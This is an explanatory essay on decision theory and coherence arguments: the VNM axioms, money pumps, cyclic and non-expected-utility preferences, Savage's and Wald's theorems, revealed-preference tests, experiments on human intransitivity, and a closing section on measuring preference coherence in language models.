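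They suggest that gaps can make Allais's choices less of a problem. Suppose Lena considers a certain $1 million as good as a 92 per cent chance of $5 million, so she prefers it to a 90 per cent chance. Their independence condition then makes a 50 per cent chance of $1 million as good to her as a 46 per cent chance of $5 million, and she prefers that 46 per cent chance to a 45 per cent chance. Transitivity would require her to prefer the 50 per cent chance of $1 million to the 45 per cent chance of $5 million. Consistency only rules out the opposite preference, so she can leave the two unranked.

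Lena may therefore choose exactly as Rosa does without violating Bossert and Suzumura's conditions. She violates the VNM version of independence, which would require a strict preference between the last two lotteries. If, like Rosa, she preferred the 45 per cent chance of $5 million and would pay a little to get it, Bossert and Suzumura's conditions would rule out her preferences too. Their theory can therefore accommodate people with no settled view about one of the choices, but not people who hold both preferences firmly.

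### A cyclic agent

A function that assigns a number to each option cannot represent a strict cycle, but a function of two options can. Let φ(L, M) be positive when the agent prefers L to M, negative when it prefers M to L, and zero when it is indifferent. Without further restrictions, we learn little from the existence of such a function, because we can construct one for any complete set of preferences by assigning 1, −1 or 0 to each pair.

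Fishburn's theory adds two restrictions. First, φ must be *skew-symmetric*, meaning φ(M, L) = −φ(L, M). Second, φ(L, M) must equal the expected value of φ(x, y) when we draw x from L and y independently from M. If L gives outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ and M gives yⱼ with probability qⱼ, then φ(L, M) is the sum of pᵢqⱼφ(xᵢ, yⱼ) over all i and j. Expected utility is the special case in which φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y).

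Fishburn's main example is about pay rises. An employee can have one of three lotteries:

- P is a 90 per cent chance of a 6 per cent rise.
- Q is a 72 per cent chance of an 8 per cent rise.
- R is a 61 per cent chance of a 10 per cent rise.

Otherwise, each lottery gives no rise. φ depends only on the difference between the two rises. Differences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percentage points give φ values of 1.2, 3, 6, 8 and 9.8. We compare P with Q by averaging φ over four cases.

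| P gives | Q gives | Probability | φ | Probability × φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 per cent | 8 per cent | 0.648 | −1.2 | −0.7776 |
| 6 per cent | No rise | 0.252 | 6 | 1.512 |
| No rise | 8 per cent | 0.072 | −8 | −0.576 |
| No rise | No rise | 0.028 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.1584, so the employee prefers P to Q. The same method gives φ(Q, R) = 0.0455 and φ(R, P) = 0.1388, so she also prefers Q to R and R to P. Fishburn finds such a cycle quite reasonable. The employee gives up a slightly larger rise for a better chance of getting a rise, until the choice is between 6 and 10 per cent, a difference large enough to justify the extra risk.

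She always prefers the larger of two sure rises, so her preferences among them have no cycle, and the percentage itself is a utility function. An agent can therefore have transitive preferences among outcomes but not among lotteries over them. The VNM theorem needs transitivity for lotteries, which an argument about sure options doesn't establish.

She also violates independence. If we mix each of P and Q half-and-half with R, φ becomes −0.0065, so she prefers the mixture with Q even though she prefers P to Q.

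Fishburn points out that an agent with cyclic preferences can also consider mixtures of its options. This is his reply to the common complaint that cycles give an agent no basis for choosing, since it prefers something else to every option. Suppose the employee gets P with probability 0.133, Q with probability 0.405 and R with probability 0.462. The value of φ between this mixture and each of the three lotteries is zero, so she prefers none of them to it. Kreweras proved in 1961 that preferences of this kind always allow such a mixture. If Carl's three preferences among pizza slices are equally strong in φ, his mixture gives him an equal chance of each slice.

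The mixture solves her problem only until the draw. If she draws Q, she will prefer P, and if she can still trade, she is back in the cycle. To avoid this, she would have to stick to the result of the draw, which again raises the question of whether resolute choice is rational.

The theory's claims about preferences can also be tested. According to Fishburn, φ exists exactly when preferences satisfy a form of continuity, the convexity condition that he also uses in a version of the VNM theorem, and a symmetry condition. The symmetry condition applies when L ≻ M ≻ N, L ≻ N, and M is as good as an even mixture of L and N. Any two mixtures of the three that are equally good must then remain equally good when L and N change places. The three conditions determine φ except for its unit. If indifference is also transitive, φ reduces to Chew and MacCrimmon's rule, which fits Rosa's preferences.

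### How far each side was right

Achmiz limited his claim to the VNM theory. If by "utility function" he meant an exact expected-utility representation, he was right that an agent who violates any of the four axioms can't have one. But an agent who violates independence can still have another kind of utility function. Rosa violates it and has a number for every lottery.

His claim is stronger for continuity. An agent like Viktor, who violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms, has no utility function of any kind over the full set of lotteries. But Viktor's preferences among the three sure outcomes do have one, and Wentworth's claim was about sure outcomes, so neither independence nor VNM continuity is relevant to it.

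Achmiz also said that transitive preferences can lack a utility function. This is true even without lotteries, though independence and VNM continuity are not the reason. Nora's preferences are transitive but have no exact representation, because she has not ranked her wedding album against a Fabergé egg. Ines's preferences are both transitive and complete, yet they have no representation of either kind.

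Ines's preferences also have no cycle, so she is a counterexample to Wentworth's claim as he first stated it, without limiting the number of states. In his reply, he excluded her by specifying that there are finitely many states. This didn't exclude Nora, but he suggested treating gaps in preferences as "I don't know" and letting the function rank those pairs in any way.

The coffee drinker who can't taste a single grain of sugar has a one-way representation, but it gives different numbers to cups between which she is indifferent. If Wentworth wanted equal numbers for those cups, she has no such function. Since her only cycles are weak, he would then have to count weak cycles as circular preferences, and the money pumps against those need extra assumptions about small payments or gambles. His claim is safest when limited to strict preferences. If no function on a finite set of sure options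 gives the higher number to the preferred option in every pair, the agent has a strict cycle.

Achmiz could accept this without changing his mind about the VNM axioms. His objection would have been correct against someone who inferred that an agent without circular preferences must maximise expected utility. Rosa and Viktor have no circular preferences, even among lotteries, and neither of them maximises expected utility.

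## What must be added to reach expected utility

Beth's ranking of pizza slices doesn't determine which gambles she should take. The VNM axioms address this by adding conditions on preferences between lotteries. Other writers have instead tried to use the idea behind the pizza example, that an agent shouldn't end up with less than it could have had.

### Trading fruit

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky moves from pizza to Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange and makes three trades.

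| Trade | Apples | Oranges | Total value if apples are worth −2 and oranges −7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 | −23 |
| 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 | −21 |
| 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 | −18 |
| 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 | −17 |

If Alice had refused every trade, she would have three more apples and the same number of oranges. Let a and o be the values of an apple and an orange to her. The first trade benefits her only if o > 4a, and the second only if o < 2a. If a is positive, no value of o satisfies both conditions, so no fixed exchange rate fits her trades.

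The last column shows what happens if a is negative. A commenter on *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* chose these values to show that every trade can make sense for someone who wants to get rid of fruit. Another commenter imagined someone who prefers two clean apples to three with worms. To call Alice's trades a mistake, we have to know that she wants more of each fruit, just as the money pump against Carl works only if he would rather keep his penny.

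Yudkowsky also claims the converse. He says that if no relative values fit Alice's trades, some rearrangement of them would give her more of at least one fruit and no less of any other. This holds only if she can accept part of an offer. Suppose she stops after two trades, with 2 apples and 2 oranges. No fixed positive values fit those trades, but she never previously held at least that much of both fruits. She could have ended with 4 apples and 2 oranges by swapping 4 apples for 1 orange and stopping there, but only if the other trader had agreed to half of the first offer.

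Yudkowsky acknowledges this problem in his example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If Robert has $4 million left, he may have to spend it all on saving 8 lives because he can't afford to save 15 for $5 million, although the second option costs less per life.

Even when offers are divisible, the argument yields only exchange rates. Suppose Alice values an orange at 2 apples and a plum at half an apple. Yudkowsky offers her a coin flip in return for one apple, with an orange for heads and three plums for tails. Both results are worth more to her than an apple, so she should accept regardless of her attitude to risk. But if tails pays only one plum, the results are worth 2 apples and half an apple, and two people who make the same trades in fruit could disagree about the gamble. Someone who averages the results gets 1.25 apples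 and accepts, while someone who judges a gamble by its worst result refuses.

### The switch and the coin

Yudkowsky aims his argument about risk at people who, like Rosa, make Allais's choices. He shows her a switch that starts at A and can be moved to B. In a minute he will flip a coin. If it lands heads, she gets nothing. If it lands tails, she gets $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million if it is at B.

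Before the flip, A gives her a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and B gives her a 45 per cent chance of $5 million. She prefers B, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, A gives her $1 million for certain and B gives her a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. She now prefers A, so she pays another penny to move the switch back.

| What Rosa does | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
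| Leaves the switch at A | Nothing | $1 million |
| Pays to move it, and after tails pays to move it back | Nothing, less a penny | $1 million, less two pennies |

She does worse than if she had left the switch alone, however the coin lands.

The argument assumes that after tails, Rosa chooses as if there had never been a coin. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) explains the role of this assumption using a 1988 result by Peter Hammond. Suppose an agent always carries out its plans, and its choice at any point depends only on what can still happen. If it prefers X to Y, it will choose X after tails, whatever heads would have brought. Since it carries out its plans, it must have planned to choose X, so it can't have preferred the plan to choose Y. Together, the two conditions imply independence, but an agent could always carry out its plans and still let its choices depend on what could have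 happened.

Foresight alone keeps Rosa from losing money in Yudkowsky's version. If she knows that she will move the switch back after tails, she has no reason to pay to move it earlier. But in Gustafsson's version, she loses a penny even with foresight. The switch starts at B, and the seller offers to lock it there for a penny. If she refuses and the coin lands tails, he will offer to move it to A for free. She knows she would accept, so refusing the lock would in effect give her a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. She prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, even after paying a penny, so she buys the lock. She could have had the same chance for free by refusing both offers.

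*On The Independence Axiom* says that agents who plan around their own later choices are immune to money pumps because they never abandon a plan. Such agents aren't immune under Gustafsson's definition, because one of them, Rosa, knowingly pays for something she could have kept for free.

Rosa can avoid paying by resolute choice. She refuses the lock, and after tails she refuses to move the switch because she planned to. *On The Independence Axiom* defends this by arguing that she should evaluate the whole plan, including what would have happened after heads. Gustafsson objects, as he does to Carl, that she would be acting against her own preference when she turns down the certain million. But Rosa has a better reason for her plan than Carl has for his, because her ranking of lotteries has no cycle and the plan gives her the lottery she ranked highest before the flip. The remaining dispute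 is whether that ranking should still guide her after the flip.

*On expected utility, part 2* appeals to the intuition that it is strange to prefer, before a coin is tossed, not to switch if it lands heads, and then to want to switch once it has. *Why you must maximize expected utility* concedes that an agent may avoid every money pump even if its choice at 12:01 depends on whether it could have decided differently at 11:59. It defends the axioms as a way for an agent to steer the future in a consistent direction. Rosa can answer that she already does, since she ranks whole plans consistently.

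### From the pump to the axioms

Exploiting someone who makes Allais's most famous choices requires a different money pump, because they can make those choices without having compared $1 million for certain with a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million.

Gustafsson uses a coin flip to decide which of the two less preferred lotteries the person will hold. If it is the one with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, they will later pay two pennies to exchange it for a certain $1 million. If it is the one with an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, they will later pay two pennies to exchange it for a 10 per cent chance of $5 million.

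| Plan | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never exchange | 5% | 50% | 45% | None |
| Always exchange | 5% | 50% | 45% | Two pennies |

The exchanges don't change the overall chances. Someone who foresees making them will therefore pay one penny at the start to avoid the offers, although they could have refused every offer for free. This pump also assumes that the person, when choosing later, ignores how the coin could have landed.

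The pump against Rosa rules out only reversals, in which someone prefers X to Y but prefers a chance of Y to the same chance of X. Independence also rules out indifference between the two chances. To exclude this indifference, Gustafsson supposes that X ≻ Y but that the two chances are equally good. He then takes a slightly worse version of X (X−) that is still better than Y. A chance of X is better than the same chance of X−, so by transitivity the chance of Y is also better than the chance of X−. But X− ≻ Y, so this is a reversal, which the pump rules out. Gustafsson uses completeness to exclude the remaining possibility, that the agent leaves the two chances unranked.

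VNM continuity is harder to defend. Suppose Viktor violates it by always preferring the lottery with the lower chance of death. If he has a lottery that gives him a prize unless he dies, he will pay $10 to have the prize for certain, whether his chance of death is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Gustafsson considers this very close to giving money away, but he calls the argument only "almost a money-pump argument" because Viktor does get a lower chance of death for his $10. He also cites a proof by Kowalczyk that nobody can force a sure loss on an agent with a rule of this kind. Such an agent satisfies the other three axioms, so avoiding sure losses isn't enough to make an agent an expected utility maximiser.

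### Prices as weighted sums

Suppose an agent already evaluates a gamble by multiplying the value of each result by a weight and adding up the products. Yudkowsky shows that the weights should then add up to 1. If they are 0.6 for heads and 0.7 for tails, the agent values a guaranteed 0.8 apples at 1.04 apples, so it will trade a whole apple for them. If the weights add up to 0.9, the agent refuses to trade one apple for a guaranteed 1.1, because it values the 1.1 apples at 0.99. Arguments of this kind, called Dutch book arguments, derive the rules of probability from the bets an agent would accept.

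In his post on asset pricing, Wentworth points out that these arguments don't explain why an agent should use weighted sums. He fills this gap with a result from finance, the fundamental theorem of asset pricing. According to the theorem, either someone can make a riskless profit, called *arbitrage*, or every asset's price is a weighted sum of what it pays in each outcome. Two tickets whose payouts depend on tomorrow's weather show how this works.

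| Ticket | Pays if it rains | Pays if it is dry | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | $3 | $1 | $1.80 |
| Picnic | $1 | $3 | $2.20 |

Suppose a trader buys three-eighths of an umbrella ticket and sells one-eighth of a picnic ticket. Together these pay $1 if it rains and nothing if it is dry, and they cost $0.675 − $0.275 = $0.40. Buying three-eighths of a picnic ticket and selling one-eighth of an umbrella ticket gives a second bundle, which pays $1 only if it is dry and costs $0.60. An asset that pays x dollars in rain and y dollars in dry weather has the same payoffs as x of the first bundle and y of the second, so its price must be 0.40x + 0.60y dollars. At any other price, the trader could buy whichever was cheaper, the asset or the bundles, and sell the other.

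If either bundle had a zero or negative price, the trader could take it without paying and might later receive a dollar. Both weights must therefore be positive if there is no arbitrage. For example, if the picnic ticket cost only $0.50, the trader could sell one umbrella ticket, buy three picnic tickets and keep $0.30. If it rained, the payments would cancel, and if it was dry, the trader would receive another $8.

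A pair of tickets, one of each kind, pays $4 in any weather. At the prices in the table the pair costs $4, so the weights add up to 1. If each ticket cost $1.80, the weights would be 0.45 each and the pair would cost $3.60. A trader who can borrow without interest, as Wentworth assumes, could then make a riskless profit. If borrowing costs money, the price may instead be an average discounted for the delay. With fewer independent assets than outcomes, several sets of weights can fit the prices.

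This argument depends on linear prices, meaning that the trader can buy or sell any amount of a ticket at one price and a bundle costs the sum of its parts. Yudkowsky admits that trading like this would be unwise in real life, because the person who chooses whether to buy or sell may know more than you do.

A cautious trader might pay at most $1 for either ticket and sell either for no less than $3. She can't lose money in any weather, because she never pays more than a ticket's lowest payment or sells for less than its highest. Yet she might pay $4 for the pair, which is certain to pay $4. No weighted sum fits her valuations, because $4 is more than the total of what she would pay for each ticket on its own.

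The weights also needn't match the agent's beliefs. Someone who considers rain and dry weather equally likely, but finds a dollar one and a half times as useful in dry weather, could have weights of 0.40 for rain and 0.60 for dry weather. The theorem also gives a weighted sum of dollars, so to get expected utility, the tickets would have to pay in units that are worth the same to the agent however many it has.

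### Wald's complete class theorem

Yudkowsky says that the real argument for expected utility is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, but that he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. The theorem compares policies, which are rules for choosing an action after each possible observation. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. As Thornley states it in *There are no coherence theorems*, the theorem is that no policy dominates the agent's if and only if the agent's policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances.

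A farmer who has to plant before knowing the weather provides a small example.

| Crop | Utility in a wet year | Utility in a dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 0 |
| Wheat | 0 | 10 |
| Barley | 4 | 4 |

Neither rice nor wheat dominates barley. But barley doesn't maximise expected utility for any probability p of a wet year, because rice has an expected score of 10p and wheat 10(1 − p), and one of these is always at least 5. The theorem still holds because the farmer can also flip a coin between rice and wheat. Under the theorem, that policy's score in each kind of year is its average over the coin flip, which is 5, so it dominates barley. If barley scored 6 in both kinds of year, no policy would dominate it, and it would have the highest expected utility when the two kinds of year are equally likely.

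Counting the coin flip as 5 means averaging utilities over known chances. A farmer who cares about the worst result could reply that the coin flip might leave them with 0 and that barley can't. The theorem derives weights for the wet and dry years, but it assumes the averaging that Rosa rejects, so it can't be used to persuade her. A commenter on *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* suspected that the theorem assumes probability at the outset and so can't justify it, which is true of the coin's probabilities.

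Thornley objects that the theorem also presupposes completeness and transitivity. The table gives each crop one number for each kind of year, so a farmer who couldn't rank rice against barley in a wet year couldn't fill in the table.

### Savage's theorem

The commenter recommended Savage's theorem instead. *Why you must maximize expected utility* explains that Savage's axioms imply that the agent has a probability distribution as well as a utility function.

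Savage replaced lotteries with *acts*, which assign an outcome to every state of the world. One act might pay $100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If an agent would rather bet $100 on rain than on snow, we can say it considers rain more likely. To turn such comparisons into numbers, we divide the possibilities into many events that the agent considers equally likely, such as long sequences of coin flips. If it would rather bet on rain than on 400 of 1,000 such events, but would rather bet on 401 of them than on rain, its probability for rain is between 0.400 and 0.401. Finer divisions narrow the range to a single number. Once the agent has probabilities, we can treat its acts as lotteries, and its choices among them determine its utilities.

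Each step needs an axiom. The agent must have a complete and transitive ranking of acts, including odd ones such as getting sunburnt if it rains. Its ranking of outcomes must not depend on which state occurs, and which event it would rather bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. The possibilities must be finely divisible. By the *sure-thing principle*, if two acts have the same outcome in some states, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what that outcome is.

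The sure-thing principle serves the same purpose as independence, and it applies even when no probabilities are given. Gustafsson describes an example by Daniel Ellsberg, in which an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone may prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The bets in each pair have the same result if the ball is yellow, so these preferences violate the principle. They are also inconsistent with any assignment of probabilities, because the first preference requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires it to be less likely.

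Savage's theorem thus assumes less about probabilities than the VNM theorem does, but like the VNM theorem, it doesn't involve trades or losses. Someone who rejects the sure-thing principle would need a separate argument for accepting it, such as the switch argument, and could again reply to that argument by appealing to resolute choice.

### Whether there are coherence theorems

In a review of Yudkowsky's essay, Wentworth complained that critics often attack the VNM theorem because it is the only coherence theorem they know. He said that it isn't the main one, and perhaps isn't a coherence theorem at all, because it takes probabilities as given, while the others generally derive them. He counted Savage's theorem and the complete class theorem among the main ones, which he summarised as showing that any system either acts like an expected utility maximiser or wastes resources.

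*There are no coherence theorems* quotes this summary among the claims it rejects. Thornley looks for a theorem stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility, and finds none among the theorems people cite.

| Result | What it assumes | What it derives | Does it mention losses or dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNM | Four axioms about lotteries with given probabilities | Utilities | No |
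| Savage | Axioms about acts | Utilities and probabilities | No |
| Complete class | A utility for each policy in each circumstance | Probabilities of the circumstances | Yes |
| Dutch book arguments | Willingness to bet at prices that match degrees of belief | Rules for degrees of belief | Yes |
| Asset pricing | Linear prices | Prices as weighted sums | Yes |

Thornley doesn't count money-pump arguments as theorems about rational or advanced agents, since they depend on disputable assumptions about how such agents choose.

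Wentworth is right that objecting to the VNM theorem's given probabilities doesn't answer Savage. But Savage's theorem doesn't show that violating its axioms wastes anything, so it can't support Wentworth's summary. The theorem Thornley asks for would be false without further assumptions. Nora, who hasn't ranked her wedding album against a Fabergé egg, doesn't maximise expected utility, yet she can avoid every dominated strategy by never choosing something worse than an option she has turned down. The asset-pricing theorem comes closest to the form Wentworth describes, but it assumes a single price for everything, which excludes people like Nora.

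Wentworth has his own doubts about the known theorems. Even an idealised financial market, which wastes no resources, generally doesn't behave like a single expected utility maximiser. He thinks the "real" coherence theorem is still undiscovered, and he is confident in expected utility because many different results point towards it. That agreement is some evidence for the conditions that the results derive in different ways, but not for completeness, which the VNM, Savage and complete class theorems all assume.

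## Cycles and independence failures in observed choices

A seller has to offer Carl all three pairs of pizza slices to reveal his cycle. Rosa, who makes Allais's choices between gambles, reveals her violation of independence in only two choices. Those choices have no gamble in common, so they can't form a cycle, and a test for cycles alone would not detect her violation.

### Afriat's test

When a shopper buys one basket of goods and could have afforded another, we infer that she considers the one she bought at least as good. If the other basket was cheaper and she always wants a little more of something, we infer that she strictly prefers the one she bought, because she could have bought the cheaper basket and spent the change. Economists call preferences inferred this way *revealed preferences*.

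In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases fits a utility function that increases with the quantities bought if and only if the revealed preferences contain no weak cycle. The theorem needs a condition like "increasing" because a function that gives every basket the same number fits any record, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

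Suppose Paula spends $9 a week on apples and pears.

| Week | Apples, per kilo | Pears, per kilo | Paula buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 kg of apples, 4 kg of pears | $6 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 kg of apples, 1 kg of pears | $6 |

Each week she turns down the other week's basket, although it would cost $3 less. To fit these choices, an increasing utility function would have to give each basket a higher number than the other, which is impossible.

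Now suppose she buys 5 kilos of apples and 2 of pears in week 1, and the reverse in week 2. Each basket still costs $9, but it would have cost $12 in the other week, so neither purchase reveals a preference between the two. We can build a utility function from the prices by valuing each basket at whichever week's prices make it cheaper. For a kilos of apples and p kilos of pears, this gives

U = the smaller of a + 2p and 2a + p.

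Both of Paula's baskets get 9. No basket she could afford in either week gets more, because it would cost at most $9 at that week's prices. For longer records, Afriat's construction also rescales each purchase's prices and adds a constant before taking the smallest value. Suitable scaling factors and constants exist whenever the record has no weak cycles.

This function is always continuous, so a finite record of purchases can't show that a buyer has no continuous utility function. Ines, who always puts water before wine, would spend all her money on water. Someone with a continuous utility function would do the same if they valued a litre of water more than the wine its price could buy at any of the recorded prices.

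Even a small mistake can make a buyer fail the test. In 1973 Afriat proposed a looser version, which counts a purchase as revealing a preference only over baskets that cost less than some fraction of the money spent. Paula's original cycle disappears when that fraction falls to two-thirds. A buyer can also fail the test without making any mistake if the shop sells only whole units, because she may be unable to spend her change.

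Passing Afriat's test doesn't show that someone maximises expected utility. Suppose that instead of fruit, Paula buys tickets that bet on a fair coin toss. A heads ticket costs $2, a tails ticket costs $1, and each pays $10 if it wins. She buys four heads tickets and one tails ticket for $9, which gives her an even chance of $40 or $10. One heads ticket and four tails tickets would have given her the same chances for $6. A single purchase can't form a cycle, so she passes the test. But in the VNM theory, the two sets of tickets are the same lottery, and no expected utility maximiser who wants more money would pay $3 extra for it. Dziewulski and colleagues list some of the tests economists have developed for expected utility.

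### Cycles in people's choices

In 1954 Kenneth May asked people to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. Each partner lacked one of three qualities: intelligence, looks or wealth. According to *Pairwise preferences in the stable marriage problem* (2018), a significant portion of the participants had the same cycle of preferences.

People who share a ranking but sometimes choose carelessly will mostly produce the same cycle, so agreement on one cycle doesn't rule out carelessness. Suppose everyone ranks A above B and B above C. A single careless choice, C over A, completes the cycle A, B, C, A, whereas the reverse cycle takes two careless choices.

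In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) repeatedly asked each participant the same questions about five gambles, each of which paid a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to overlook the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to take the better chance when the difference was large. Baumann's Fred, who ignores a $2 difference in the price of a meal but not a $4 one, reasons in much the same way.

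Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Each chose between every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. The first participant chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but a over e only 15 per cent.

Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if the participant chose it more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight participants had intransitive preferences, and his statistical test rejected transitivity for five. One participant described using exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. When asked whether this rule could make his choices intransitive, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

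### Changing rankings

A person can choose one option over another most of the time without having a settled preference for it. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an academic adviser who meets a student three times a week, always at whichever of two places is closer to where she has just taught.

| Day | Closest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
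| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

If the student is offered every pair equally often on each day, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. By Tversky's standard she has a cycle, even though her ranking is transitive every day. Nurmi's three universities produced a cycle in the same way, with criteria in place of days.

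Regenwetter and colleagues instead asked whether some mixture of transitive rankings could produce the choices. If it could, then any three options must satisfy the *triangle inequality*:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The inequality holds because the left side is at most 1 for every ranking without ties, counting 1 for each comparison that holds and 0 for each that doesn't. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C, and the left side is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If either of the first two comparisons fails, the left side is again at most 1. Averaging over rankings can't raise it above 1. With five or fewer options, choice probabilities that satisfy every such inequality always fit some mixture of rankings.

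For the adviser, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another adviser chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent and A over C 70 per cent. He passes Tversky's test, but his total is 1.1, so no mixture of transitive rankings fits his choices.

Tversky's first participant violates six of these inequalities. For a, d and e, the total is 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. But with only 20 choices per pair, a mixture of transitive rankings could easily have produced violations of this size by chance. Six of the eight participants violated at least one inequality, but Regenwetter and colleagues found statistically significant violations for only one participant. They also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled many people's choices, including May's, and found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce.

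They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 people they hadn't screened. Each person saw three sets of five gambles, two with cash prizes and one with prizes such as coffees and paperbacks, and chose 20 times between the two gambles in each pair within a set. Of the 54 tests, one for each person and set, two showed a significant violation, both by the same person.

These results make a settled cycle like Carl's look rare, since his total would be 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. They are weaker evidence that people's preferences are always transitive. If Carl followed his cycle in odd weeks and its reverse in even weeks, he would choose each slice half the time in every pair, and his total would be only 1/2. We would have to look at each week separately to find the cycles.

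The statistical test assumes that each choice comes from a fresh random draw of a ranking. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts this approach with another way of analysing the same kind of data. Researchers can also estimate how often someone chooses by mistake by asking the same question twice in a session, when the person's tastes have probably not changed. Others have used response times, since people tend to decide more slowly between options they value about equally. They have found some cycles that they say no transitive preferences with noise could explain.

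Later work on Tversky's gambles also supports his account. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, reviewed six replications and found many people who violated his more-than-half standard in the predicted way. This doesn't refute Regenwetter and colleagues, because the adviser violates the standard too. But a mixture of rankings doesn't explain why the violations follow Tversky's prediction. For choices between romantic partners, the evidence favours transitivity. In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, Wang, He and He compared four transitive models of repeated choices with four that allow intransitive preferences, and all the transitive models did better.

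### Testing independence

Random slips and changing tastes also complicate tests of independence. Experimenters can give someone Rosa's two choices, where the second pair of lotteries is the same as the first except that every chance of winning is halved.

| First choice | Second choice | Fits independence? |
|---|---|---|
| Certain $1 million | 50 per cent chance of $1 million | Yes |
| 90 per cent chance of $5 million | 45 per cent chance of $5 million | Yes |
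| Certain $1 million | 45 per cent chance of $5 million | No |
| 90 per cent chance of $5 million | 50 per cent chance of $1 million | No |

Suppose everyone in a group maximises expected utility and prefers the certain million. Halving the chances also halves the difference in expected utility, so slips may be more common in the second choice. If people slip 5 per cent of the time in the first choice and 25 per cent in the second, about 24 per cent will choose as Rosa does and about 4 per cent will do the opposite. An experimenter would find a strong Allais pattern even though everyone's preferences satisfy independence.

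Repeating the questions helps here too. If a person's tastes change from day to day but always fit expected utility, and she never slips, she must choose the certain million as often as she chooses the 50 per cent chance of it (leaving ties aside). If her tastes are fixed and she slips less than half the time, the two proportions can differ, but they must both be above one-half or both below it. Someone who usually takes the certain million, and usually takes the 45 per cent chance of $5 million over the 50 per cent chance of $1 million, fits neither description. Changing tastes and slips together could still explain her choices, but only if she slips more often with some tastes than with others.

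Many studies report violations of independence, as Fishburn and Wakker noted, but Regenwetter and colleagues warn that claims to have refuted any axiom of expected utility are hard to substantiate when choices vary. Their own results don't show that independence holds. If Rosa always followed Quiggin's rule, which gives every lottery a number, she would satisfy every triangle inequality and still violate independence.

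### Measurements in language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested 23 large language models available by February 2025, including GPT-4o, separately for cycles and for expected utility. The researchers wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked the models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and repeated the questions with the options reversed.

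They then sampled groups of three outcomes and checked for cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the groups contained one. Coin flips would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of groups, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. The models' rate of cycles fell as they became more capable, as measured by a test of general knowledge.

They also treated larger models' more decisive and consistent answers as a sign of completeness. Decisiveness is a poor measure of completeness, because a model can be indecisive when it is indifferent between two options, and indifference isn't a preferential gap. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so they couldn't express indifference or a gap. Regenwetter and colleagues make the same complaint about experiments on people. Slightly improving one option, as in the test with Nora's egg and album, could have helped to distinguish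 indifference from a gap.

To test for expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome and each lottery a number that predicted how often a model would choose it over others. They then compared the number for each lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' numbers. The average gap was smaller in more capable models. They found a similar trend for uncertain events without stated probabilities, comparing, for example, a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with victories by individual candidates.

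This test is stricter than the VNM axioms require. The outcomes' numbers come from how reliably a model chooses one thing over another, but an agent can maximise expected utility on a different scale. Omar's strength-of-preference scale differs from his VNM scale, so he would fail a test that used his strength of preference. If the gap were zero for every lottery, the model would satisfy the axioms. A small average gap is weaker evidence, because the gap could still be large for the few lotteries where an Allais pattern would appear.

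The models' answers to these paired questions also only partly predicted their answers to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. There, the largest models named the option with the highest number just over 60 per cent of the time.

### What choices can show about rationality

How often people have cyclic preferences or violate independence doesn't determine whether doing so is irrational. Independence could still be a requirement of rationality if most people made Rosa's choices, and cycles could still be harmless if nobody had them. Mazeika and colleagues' results also don't show that a model with few cycles has good reasons for its choices, since preferences for terrible outcomes can be transitive.

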